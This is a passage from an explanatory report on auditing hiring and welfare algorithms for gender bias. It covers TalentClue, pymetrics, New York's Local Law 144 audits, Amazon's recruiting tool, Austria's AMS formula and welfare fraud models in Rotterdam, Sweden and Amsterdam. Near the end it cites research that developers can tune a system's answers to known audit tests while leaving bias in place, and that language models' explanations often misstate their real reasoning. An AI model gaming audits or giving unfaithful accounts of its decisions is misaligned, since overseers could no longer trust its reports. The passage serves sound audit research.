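TalentClue's matching rules, the weight it gives each piece of information and any fairness tests it has run are proprietary. Galdón-Clavell writes that they "were not made available" to the agency or the auditors, but does not say whether the company refused a request. The agency therefore could not check the system it was using.

The stage at which a gap appears gives some clues about its cause. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell between matching and shortlisting. If "matched" means that TalentClue had already returned the profile, the share fell after the software's search, which suggests that the staff caused the drop. But TalentClue also ranks the profiles. If it ranked men first and staff read only the top of the list, the software would have caused a gap that appeared in the staff's choices. The difference in salaries already existed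 at the matching stage, so it must have come from the vacancies, the search terms, the candidates' profiles or the software.

Employers could have caused either gap without using TalentClue. An employer that wanted a man for a job could have said so on the phone, and agency staff who had learned what an employer liked might have stopped proposing women. The agency kept no record that would show whether either happened.

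Candidates' own choices might also explain the gap in full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that they cannot, because staff decide which candidates are matched with which jobs. Yet one of the paper's charts refers to the salary of the "role applied to", and the text mentions a growing volume of applications. Even if staff did all the matching, a woman who needed shorter hours might have said so in her profile or turned a job down before the shortlist was final. Her record in the file would look the same as that of a woman whom staff passed over.

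Galdón-Clavell accepts that the data cannot show how much candidates, software and staff each contributed to the disparity. The audit is good evidence that women and men had different results in this service, but weak evidence about whether TalentClue is biased. Separating the causes would require a log of every search, with its filters and the full ranked list. The agency could then repeat old searches on a copy of the database with candidates' sexes swapped. If the list changed, the software would be responding to gender. Otherwise, the agency could examine what staff did with the list.

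### A gap that narrowed by itself

In 2017, the shortlisting rates of men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points. By 2022, the difference was less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy.

The gap narrowed partly because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the 2017 figures imply rates of about 21.3% and 14.8%, an impact ratio of 0.69. If this ratio had stayed the same while the overall rate halved, the gap in 2022 would have been about 3.3 points. The actual gap was 1.3 points, a ratio of about 0.87, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well. The reason isn't clear from the records, and the 2017 figures cover only four months.

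An auditor working in 2017 would have reported a severe disparity, and one working in 2022 a mild one. The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs combines all five years and may not match the ratio in any of them. It could also exaggerate the gap within each year if women's share of mid-salary entries grew over time. A larger share of women's entries than of men's would then fall in the later years, when everyone had a lower chance of being shortlisted.

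### How a total can hide two gaps

Combining decisions from different jobs can hide gender disparities that exist in each of them. Suppose two jobs each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. An algorithm shortlists 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The combined records show 80 men and 80 women shortlisted, so the disparities are visible only when each job is analysed separately.

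| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against women |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against men |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

In each job, the z statistic is about 2.8, so both results count as adverse impact, but the combined figures show no difference between men and women. Women's greater success in job B does not help a woman who wanted job A, and her loss is greater if job A pays better.

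But splitting the data by job makes a gap harder to detect, because each comparison covers fewer people. If each job had only 20 men and 20 women, with the same selection rates, z would be about 1.3 and neither gap would be significant.

### The pymetrics records

Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to look at jobs separately. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The main difficulty in Barcelona is also absent, because each recommendation comes directly from a model that scored the applicant's games. Any disparity in the recommendations therefore arises before a recruiter can intervene.

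The main findings concern race. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier analysed totals of this kind and found nothing that called for scrutiny. But one in ten positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian people. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

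Grouping similar jobs also hid most of this. Only one occupational group, architecture and engineering, had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. An auditor who published one figure for all finance jobs and another for all sales jobs would have missed the problem in both groups.

The gender results, given in the appendix, are much milder. Overall, the models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, but they had adverse impact on women in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those tested, and on men in one. Those 17 positions received 4,825 applications from women, only about half a percent of all women's applications. At the men's rate, women would have received 1,218 more recommendations there. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so most of these 17 gaps are probably real.

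Analysing sex and race together shows a disadvantage for Black women that would barely appear in a report on women as a whole. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them, measured against the most selected combination of race and sex. For Black men, the figure was 35%. Because both figures are high, race accounts for most of the disadvantage.

The gender gaps may be small partly because pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before an employer uses it. The measured gaps may also not represent all applicants, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about gender, and the 52% of applicants with no recorded gender may have applied to employers whose models behaved differently. The findings are about games, which contain no names or career histories, and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

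Bommasani and colleagues had more independence than most researchers who rely on a company for data. Their agreement let pymetrics read a draft 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, but gave it no right to block the findings. They worry that results like theirs will discourage other vendors from sharing data.

### What New York's bias audits compute

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish an analysis of this kind. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

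For software that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For software that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the requirement to publish, although it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

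The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose software scores 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women's impact ratio at the interview stage is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, concluded before the law took effect that an impact ratio based on the median cannot reliably detect bias, because it does not account for the rest of the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that has since carried out many of the audits.

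Auditors may also combine data from several employers and many kinds of job. The city's worked example does this, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that it blurs the distinctions their study found to matter. An employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found what appeared to be the same results for HireVue's software in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit contained no information about how the software treats anybody.

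*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process around it. In Barcelona, that choice would determine whether an auditor examined TalentClue's lists, the staff's shortlists or the people hired.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then publish nothing. An outsider cannot tell that employer from one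 that is ignoring the law.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. About half of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but all of those ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none compared women with men overall. Like the pymetrics study, this suggests that large overall gaps between women and men are uncommon in hiring software. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because employers with bad results had the most reason to decide the law did not apply to them.

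Most audits also lacked demographic data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The true figure may be lower still, since even that calculation assumes the worst possible results for the missing people.

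The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little to look for violations on its own initiative. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account matches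 DLA Piper's.

The Comptroller found problems with compliance, which don't show that any employer's software was biased. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but when Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

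### What Eightfold's pass means

Eightfold sells software that rates how well a candidate fits a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. In March 2026 the auditing firm BABL AI passed Eightfold's matching model under Local Law 144, and Eightfold published the figures in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). Eightfold ran the tests itself, on data from January 2024 to December 2025.

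| | Assessments | Scored at or above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,435,471 | 62.8% | 1.000 |
| Men | 13,381,312 | 60.5% | 0.962 |
| Gender unknown | 74,997,062 | Not included | Not included |

The samples are so large that chance cannot explain why women scored slightly higher. But the difference doesn't show that the model is biased towards women, because the women may have been better qualified or may have applied for jobs that suited them better.

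Both percentages are well above 50 partly because the audit counts people who score exactly at the median as well as those above it. With only eleven possible scores, many candidates will tie. People who state their gender may also score higher than people who don't. The figures are of little use for comparing women and men at the top of the scale. An employer that interviews only candidates with five stars would need the share of women and the share of men who get five stars, which the published results do not include.

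Records that don't list a gender make up 76% of the total. Suppose they have the same mix of women and men as the rest, and that 55% of the men and 39% of the women among them scored at or above the median. The impact ratio for all women would then be about 0.79, below the four-fifths line. That would be a large gap, and there is no evidence of it, but the audit can't rule it out. The size of the 24 million sample doesn't correct for any differences between the people in it and the 75 million left out.

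Eightfold's summary also wrongly states that women scored higher than men in every racial and ethnic group. In its own table, 62.1% of Asian women reached the median, compared with 64.1% of Asian men. Asian women had the lowest impact ratio of any combination, at 0.88, followed closely by White men.

Besides these ratios, the pass covers the company's governance and its assessment of risks, which BABL AI reviews using the method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). For the risk assessment, the auditors looked at screenshots and meeting minutes and spoke to the staff responsible. These checks can show that someone at Eightfold is in charge of monitoring bias, but not that the monitoring works.

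Eightfold commissioned the audit, as vendors commonly do. According to the audit report, BABL AI's fee was fixed and did not depend on the verdict. That removes one incentive to be lenient, but a vendor can still choose a different auditor the following year. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that stated in its reports whether a tool had passed and had never published a failure. They do not name the firm in their text. The tools may all have deserved to pass, or vendors may not have released the reports of failures.

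Passing this audit is reasonable evidence that, among candidates who stated their gender, Eightfold's model did not strongly favour one sex over the other across all customers and jobs combined. The audit would not reveal a gap in one employer's engineering jobs if an opposite gap in another's nursing jobs cancelled it out. Eightfold says the audit does not certify the model as free of bias.

Employers can get the missing figures more easily than outsiders can. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, advises them to require vendors by contract to report selection rates for each position and demographic group, according to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Bana also suggests letting through a small random sample of the candidates the software would reject and recording how they perform. If the women in that sample do as well at work as the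 women the software recommended, the software has been turning away good candidates for no benefit to the employer.

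## Insiders, official documents and models obtained by journalists

The Barcelona agency had five years of results, but Galdón-Clavell found that it had no access to the matching rules of the software it used. Outsiders have sometimes learned more about how a system works. Reporters have spoken to people who worked on a system, operators have published or released documents, and a few public bodies have handed over a model or the data behind it.

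Insiders can describe tests that a company never published, but readers have to trust their memory and motives. A document gives exact wording and numbers, though it may describe a plan that staff never carried out. An investigator with a copy of the model can run new tests, but needs records of real cases to find out whom its errors affected.

### Amazon's experimental recruiting tool

The best-known accusation of gender bias in hiring software rests on insiders' accounts. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, cited five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said a team in Edinburgh had been building programs since 2014 to find promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years,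 mostly from men, and taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms.

By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. According to the sources, the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". One person said it also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon changed the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but it could not be sure the programs would not use other proxies for gender. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

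The male majority among past applicants does not fully explain the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, including 10% of the women who used the word "women's". Nothing in those outcomes would lead a model trained to predict who was hired to mark the word down. It would learn a penalty if Amazon had hired women who used the word at a lower rate than other applicants, or if the team had trained it to find résumés that resembled most of the earlier ones. Dastin does not report what the team trained the models to predict.

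The sources said that, besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people and was producing almost random results when Amazon shut the project down. The shutdown is therefore not in itself an admission that the tool discriminated.

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Reuters's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but had never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both accounts could be true if recruiters browsed the rankings and then assessed candidates in the usual way.

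Many later accounts claim more than Reuters reported. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* says that the tool "was rejecting women candidates", and the title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* suggests that Amazon had been using it to hire people for three years. Reuters did not report that Amazon used the tool regularly or that it had turned down any woman because of it. The team also wanted the software to search the web for people worth recruiting, so some of the people it ranked low may never have applied.

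Reuters had five sources who gave specific details, and Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems. Together, these are reasonable evidence that the models penalised the word "women's". But Reuters published no documents or test results, so nobody outside Amazon knows how large the penalty was or whether it kept anyone from getting a job.

### The Austrian employment service's formula

The size of a penalty is public for AMS, Austria's public employment service. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) sets out a method for predicting an unemployed person's chance of finding work. AMS planned to use the predictions to sort people into three groups. The high group would be people with more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months. The low group would be people with less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work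 within two years. Everyone else would be in the middle group, the main target for training and other support.

For the short-term chance, the formula adds up points for a person's characteristics:

*x* = 0.10 − 0.14 (if a woman) − 0.15 (if she has care duties) − 0.70 (if aged 50 or over) + …

It then converts the total into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The published weights add and deduct nothing for an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, has a steady work record in services and lives in a district with a good job market. The table applies the weights to him and to a second young man, who comes from another EU country, has completed an apprenticeship and works in production. It then changes only sex and care duties.

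| Starting profile | Man | Woman | Woman with care duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian, compulsory schooling, services | 52.5% | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| Other EU citizen, apprenticeship, production | 67.0% | 63.9% | 60.3% |

Being a woman would lower the first person's short-term chance by about three and a half percentage points, while being 50 or over would lower it by 17. The second man would be in the high group, but a woman with the same record would score lower and be in the middle group, which would make her eligible for more support. A deduction could make someone near the lower cut-off eligible for less support, but this formula cannot be used to calculate how often, because it covers only the short-term chance.

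### Describing the labour market or discriminating

After the formula became public, Austria's ombud for equal treatment asked AMS why it made deductions for women. The chairman replied in AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019) that the weights only reflected its data on who found work. He pointed out that AMS had 96 versions of the model, and that long-term unemployed women received an addition instead of a deduction. Unemployed women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the low group and especially the high group. AMS had so far calculated people's scores but had not used them to treat anyone differently.

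Critics objected that the model carried past discrimination in the labour market into the distribution of public help. They can be right even if the model describes that market accurately. The weight for gender measures the average difference between women and men who are alike on the other recorded characteristics, and that difference could exist because employers prefer men. Using the model would then mean treating an individual woman according to how employers had treated other women.

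AMS said its analysis had found that care duties affected only women's chances, so the formula ignores them for men. A father who must collect his children at four o'clock gets no deduction, though a mother with the same obligation does. The rule may be accurate on average and still be wrong about this father's chances.

Whether a low score harms anyone also depends on what the service does with it. AMS told the ombud that people in the low group could choose external centres, which would give them at least twice as much attention as its own advisers did. It conceded that low chances might exclude people from some funded programmes and that this could amount to indirect unequal treatment, but argued that special programmes for disadvantaged groups would limit the risk. Advisers were supposed to question each score and could overrule it. In a trial comparison, they had agreed with the algorithm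 in three out of four cases.

*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) uses a simplified model to predict the effects of such an allocation rule over time. The model assumes that women do worse than men in the labour market only because of care duties. In the model, a rule that, like Austria's, reserves programmes for people with middling chances of finding work widens the gender gap in re-employment to 17 percentage points, whereas a rule based on practice in Flanders narrows it. The prediction depends on enough women with care duties falling below the lower cut-off, but AMS reported that women were under-represented in its low group.

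According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), AMS piloted the system briefly in autumn 2018, never used it live and had put it on hold because of legal objections. The published formula is therefore strong evidence of how the system was designed, but it doesn't show that any woman lost a training place.

### Testing the formula on young people in Vienna

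Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, ran the first test of the Austrian model on real people to look specifically at fairness. They rebuilt the model's young-adult version from its published coefficients, applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, and compared its predictions with who had found work.

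The model gave a high chance of finding work to women more often than to men, by 19 percentage points. Women in the test data had found work more often than men, but only by 9 points. Among people who did not find work, the model wrongly gave a high chance to women more often than to men, also by 19 points. A person wrongly placed in the high group would miss out on support, so the error would harm women, even though critics had attacked the model for scoring women too low.

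This is consistent with the deduction in the published formula. The −0.14 comes from the model for people with a complete four-year record, while Achterhold and colleagues used the coefficients for young adults. Women as a group can also score higher than men despite a deduction, if they have more of the characteristics that raise the score.

The test set held about 200 people. The published rates imply that the model put only about 20 of them in the high group, roughly 18 women and 2 men. A split this lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only half of the people rated high found work, compared with the 80% or more that AMS had claimed for its system. The sample covers only young people in one city, and some of them may have found work because an adviser had supported them.

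AMS had told the ombud that it would keep young adults in the middle group whatever their score, because people under 25 had a right to training. If it had kept to this plan, the wrong predictions would not have reduced these women's support. The study is better evidence of how the formula scores people than of what would have happened to them.

Achterhold and colleagues also tried a different cut-off for each sex. This reduced the gap in high ratings from 19 points to 2, but the share of high ratings that proved correct fell from 50% to 38%.

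### Requesting a model from a public body

Many countries have freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone ask a public body for its records. A request can cover the code, the list of inputs, internal evaluations, the trained model and policy documents, but it rarely produces all of them. When a campaigner from the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the source code of the employment model, AMS (2019) began its reply by listing general-purpose software that the developers had used, such as a database program.

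The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for material on systems that score welfare recipients. It centred its first investigation on Rotterdam because the city was unusually open, not because its system was unusual. Journalists can test only what they receive, so the models made public are not necessarily the worst. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) adds that Rotterdam released key information by accident and that most municipalities disclose far less.

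### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains how Lighthouse Reports obtained the version used in 2020 and 2021. The city released the code and the list of 315 inputs, which included gender, and after about a year of negotiation it released the model itself. Citing privacy, it refused to hand over the training data and sent charts instead. But the file containing the charts also held the underlying records of about 12,700 people, without their names. Rotterdam later asked the journalists to delete the records, and they decided to wait until after publication to do so.

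The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so the effect of being a woman depended on a person's other answers. Unlike in Austria, nobody could read this effect directly from the model. The journalists therefore ran a paired test on it. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the model's scores.

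The model gave the female versions higher risk scores, by almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the cut-off set to flag a tenth of people, about 11.3% of the female versions and 9.0% of the male ones were flagged. Being recorded as a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

When the journalists compared the actual women and men in the data, the gap in scores was only half as large, so other characteristics must have partly offset the effect of gender. They also repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the training data. In those records, men were flagged slightly more often than women overall, but changing a person's gender to female still raised the score. There is therefore solid evidence that the model treated being a woman as a sign of risk, but it is less clear that the model led Rotterdam to investigate a larger share of women than of men.

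The effect of gender was also small compared with that of other inputs. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and age mattered more than any other input. Braun and colleagues report that mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics, but most of that difference comes from parenthood, past relationships and finances.

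Rotterdam did not release the results of its investigations, so the journalists could not check whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often. The training data were not a reliable guide to this either. About half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, and some had been investigated because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups. If tips uncovered more violations than other methods and more often concerned women, the model would have learned to associate women with violations even if women broke the rules no more often than men.

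The city accepted the findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The code included a check for whether one gender was over-represented among the people flagged, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. According to the version of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had also warned of possible bias before the city paused the model.

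van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified the bias before it used the model, by examining the input categories in the light of the history of Dutch welfare. The list of inputs was certainly a warning, because it included gender. But it could not have told anyone whether being a woman would raise or lower the score.

### Sweden's wrongly flagged parents

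Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. From 2021, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked the agency for information about the model. The agency repeatedly refused, saying fraudsters could use the information, and once declared that figures it had already published were confidential. The journalists then found a 2018 report by the agency's supervisory body and asked that body for the data behind the report, which it released.

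Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* describes the file. It covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and it records whether investigators found a mistake in each claim. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample shows how often women and men make mistakes when no algorithm has chosen them.

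The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, selecting roughly six in every thousand women and four in every thousand men. Among people who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged. Yet women in the random sample had not made more mistakes than men. That sample is small enough to miss a difference of a few percentage points, but an older experiment supports this finding. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) estimated that 19% of women's use of the benefit was excessive, compared with 28% of men's.

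The investigation results also count against the idea that the model selected more women because their claims were riskier. If that had been the reason, investigators should have found mistakes at least as often among the selected women as among the selected men. They found mistakes 1.08 times as often among the men.

The file does not show why this happened. The agency refused to disclose the inputs, so nobody outside the agency knows whether the model used gender or something related to it, such as income. The journalists also could not analyze gender together with income or education, because they had received a separate version of the data for each characteristic.

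The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator made the final decision. Investigators can clear an innocent parent, but the data do not record what harm the investigation did her in the meantime. The agency also had its own test for equal treatment, which the 2017 model would have passed for women, but the test was very lenient. Women made up 56% of the random sample, and a model could have raised their share of those investigated to almost 78% without failing the test's first step.

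Lighthouse Reports (2024) also drew on confidential sources and reported that the agency's own data protection officer had objected to how it used such systems. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and cited the journalists' article in its letter (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency stopped using the model that summer, and IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency had earlier said the system fully complied with Swedish law, so the withdrawal does not mean it accepted the accusation.

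### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's problems. Its model used 15 inputs, not including gender, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that the city complied immediately when journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran tests designed by the journalists on its own computers and sent them the totals.

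The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. To correct this, the city changed how much weight different past cases had in training, but it did not try to correct for gender. The city then used the new version on all incoming applications from June to August 2023.

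In this live pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-citizens. The gender gap may also have reversed, because Lighthouse Reports says most of the gaps did and describes the earlier problem as one affecting men. The city's staff, whom the model was meant to improve on, had also wrongly investigated women more often than men.

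The 22% is a difference in the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, so it depends partly on how many applications in each group had nothing wrong with them. If 95% of women's applications and 90% of men's were in order, and the model flagged the same proportion of those, women would be about 6% more likely to be wrongly flagged because more of their applications were in order. Such a difference could explain part of the 22%, though probably not all of it.

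Because the model did not use gender, the gap must have come from inputs related to gender, from differences in the applications themselves or from chance. The pilot lasted only three months, and the gap may depend on who happened to apply. The journalists also had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the city's figures largely matched its internal reports, and it had little reason to invent results that made its model look worse.

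The pilot also led to more investigations without finding many more problems, and the city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the model.

### A weight, a changed input and a record of errors

The investigations produced different kinds of evidence, which can support different conclusions about the same system. For example, a fraud model might give everyone 40 points, add 5 for being a woman and 20 for an irregular income, and flag anyone who reaches 60. If 10 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men have an irregular income, the model flags 10 women and 50 men, even though it adds points for being a woman.

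The weight counts against women, but changing a person's gender would never change whether the model flags them, because everyone with an irregular income reaches 60, and nobody else does. The model flags 50 men and 10 women. If investigators clear 40 of the men and 8 of the women, they will have wrongly investigated five times as many men as women. An auditor who correctly read only the formula would find a bias against women, and one who correctly read only the investigation records would find a bias against men.

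A weight such as Austria's −0.14 proves that the designers' formula treats two otherwise identical people differently because of sex. Its practical effect depends on how close people are to a cut-off and what happens to them on either side of it. Changing the inputs to Rotterdam's model proves more, because it shows how often gender would have altered the result for realistic people. Like any paired test, it leaves out the effect of characteristics that are more common among women. In Amsterdam, where gender was not an input, the same test would have found no effect.

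A record of wrongful investigations, like Sweden's, reflects the effects of every input and covers people whom investigators cleared. Of these forms of evidence, it comes closest to showing actual harm, but it cannot identify the cause. To look for the cause, the Swedish agency could have scored the 2017 claims twice, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, if its model used gender. Otherwise, it could have retrained the model several times, leaving out a different input each time, and checked whether it flagged fewer of the women who had made no mistake.

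## What cannot be seen from outside, and what access would change

The Swedish agency could look for the cause of its model's errors because it has the model, the inputs and the claims. Outsiders seldom have all three, and the questions they can answer depend on what they have.

| Access | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as search results or an advert's audience | Whether women and men get unequal results | What caused the gap |
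| Unlimited queries | Whether changing the gender changes the output, and how often the system gets known cases wrong | How real applicants fare, and what happens with inputs nobody tried |
| Decision records | How real women and men fared, job by job | Whether the software, the staff or the applicants caused the gap |
| Model internals, such as the weights | What information the model uses, and how much it matters | What staff do with the output |
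| Documents and staff | What the system was for, and what the operator tested and knew | Whether the system behaves as described |

One kind of access can't replace another. In Rotterdam the journalists had the complete model but not the results of the investigations, while in Sweden they had the results but not the inputs.

### The argument over black-box tests

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers will miss serious faults. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A hiring model might mark women down only if their CV mentions a move abroad, and an auditor whose test CVs include no such move would find no gap. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can establish how the system treats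 inputs the auditor hasn't tried.

An auditor who queries a system also tests all its parts at once. If a company puts a filter over a biased model, the auditor sees only the filtered answers and can't tell whether the bias would return without the filter. A developer who knows which tests auditors use can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying bias in place.

Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. In the earlier fraud example, everyone starts with 40 points, and the 5 added for being a woman never change who reaches 60, so a paired test of the decisions finds nothing. Anyone who had read the formula could predict that, if the operator lowered the cut-off to 45, the system would flag every woman but only the men with an irregular income.

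An auditor with access to a model's internals can test whether they contain information about gender. Casper and colleagues describe a similar test for a chatbot suspected of pandering to its users' political views. The auditor trains a simple program to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's intermediate calculations. If the program does no better than chance, the chatbot is probably not adapting to the user's politics, and this is stronger evidence than a list of neutral answers. An auditor could use the same test to look for gender in a model that screens résumés. Guessing gender successfully would prove less than failing to, because a model can hold information without using it. Failure would not be conclusive either, since the information may be there in a form that a simple program can't find.

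Asking a chatbot why it rejected a woman is no substitute for access to the system itself. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. The same training data or method can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data or the method can't tell how the finished system behaves. The paper compares querying to crash-testing a car. The auditor gets evidence about that particular system without the company having to reveal its code, and can repeat the test after an update. But the auditor can't learn from queries what the developers intended, which can matter in US law.

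These positions are compatible. One sound test that finds a clear gap is enough to show that a disparity exists, and Buolamwini and Gebru showed this for three commercial services without seeing any code. To show that a system has no disparity, an auditor would have to test all the inputs that matter, and an auditor can't confirm from queries alone that the tests have covered them.

### Why finding no gap proves little

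An auditor may also find nothing because the test was too small. Suppose a system approves 51% of men and 49% of women. The impact ratio is 0.96, far above the four-fifths line, but if 100,000 women apply each year, 2,000 fewer of them are approved than if they had the men's rate. With *s*ₘ and *s*𝓌 again standing for the two selection rates, the number of people of each sex that the auditor needs is roughly

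*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *s*ₘ(1 − *s*ₘ) + *s*𝓌(1 − *s*𝓌) ] / (*s*ₘ − *s*𝓌)²

= 7.84 × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The auditor needs about 19,600 people in all to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the same chance as in the proposed LinkedIn experiment. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many people.

| True gap, with selection rates around 50% | People needed of each sex |
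|---|---|
| 20 points | about 95 |
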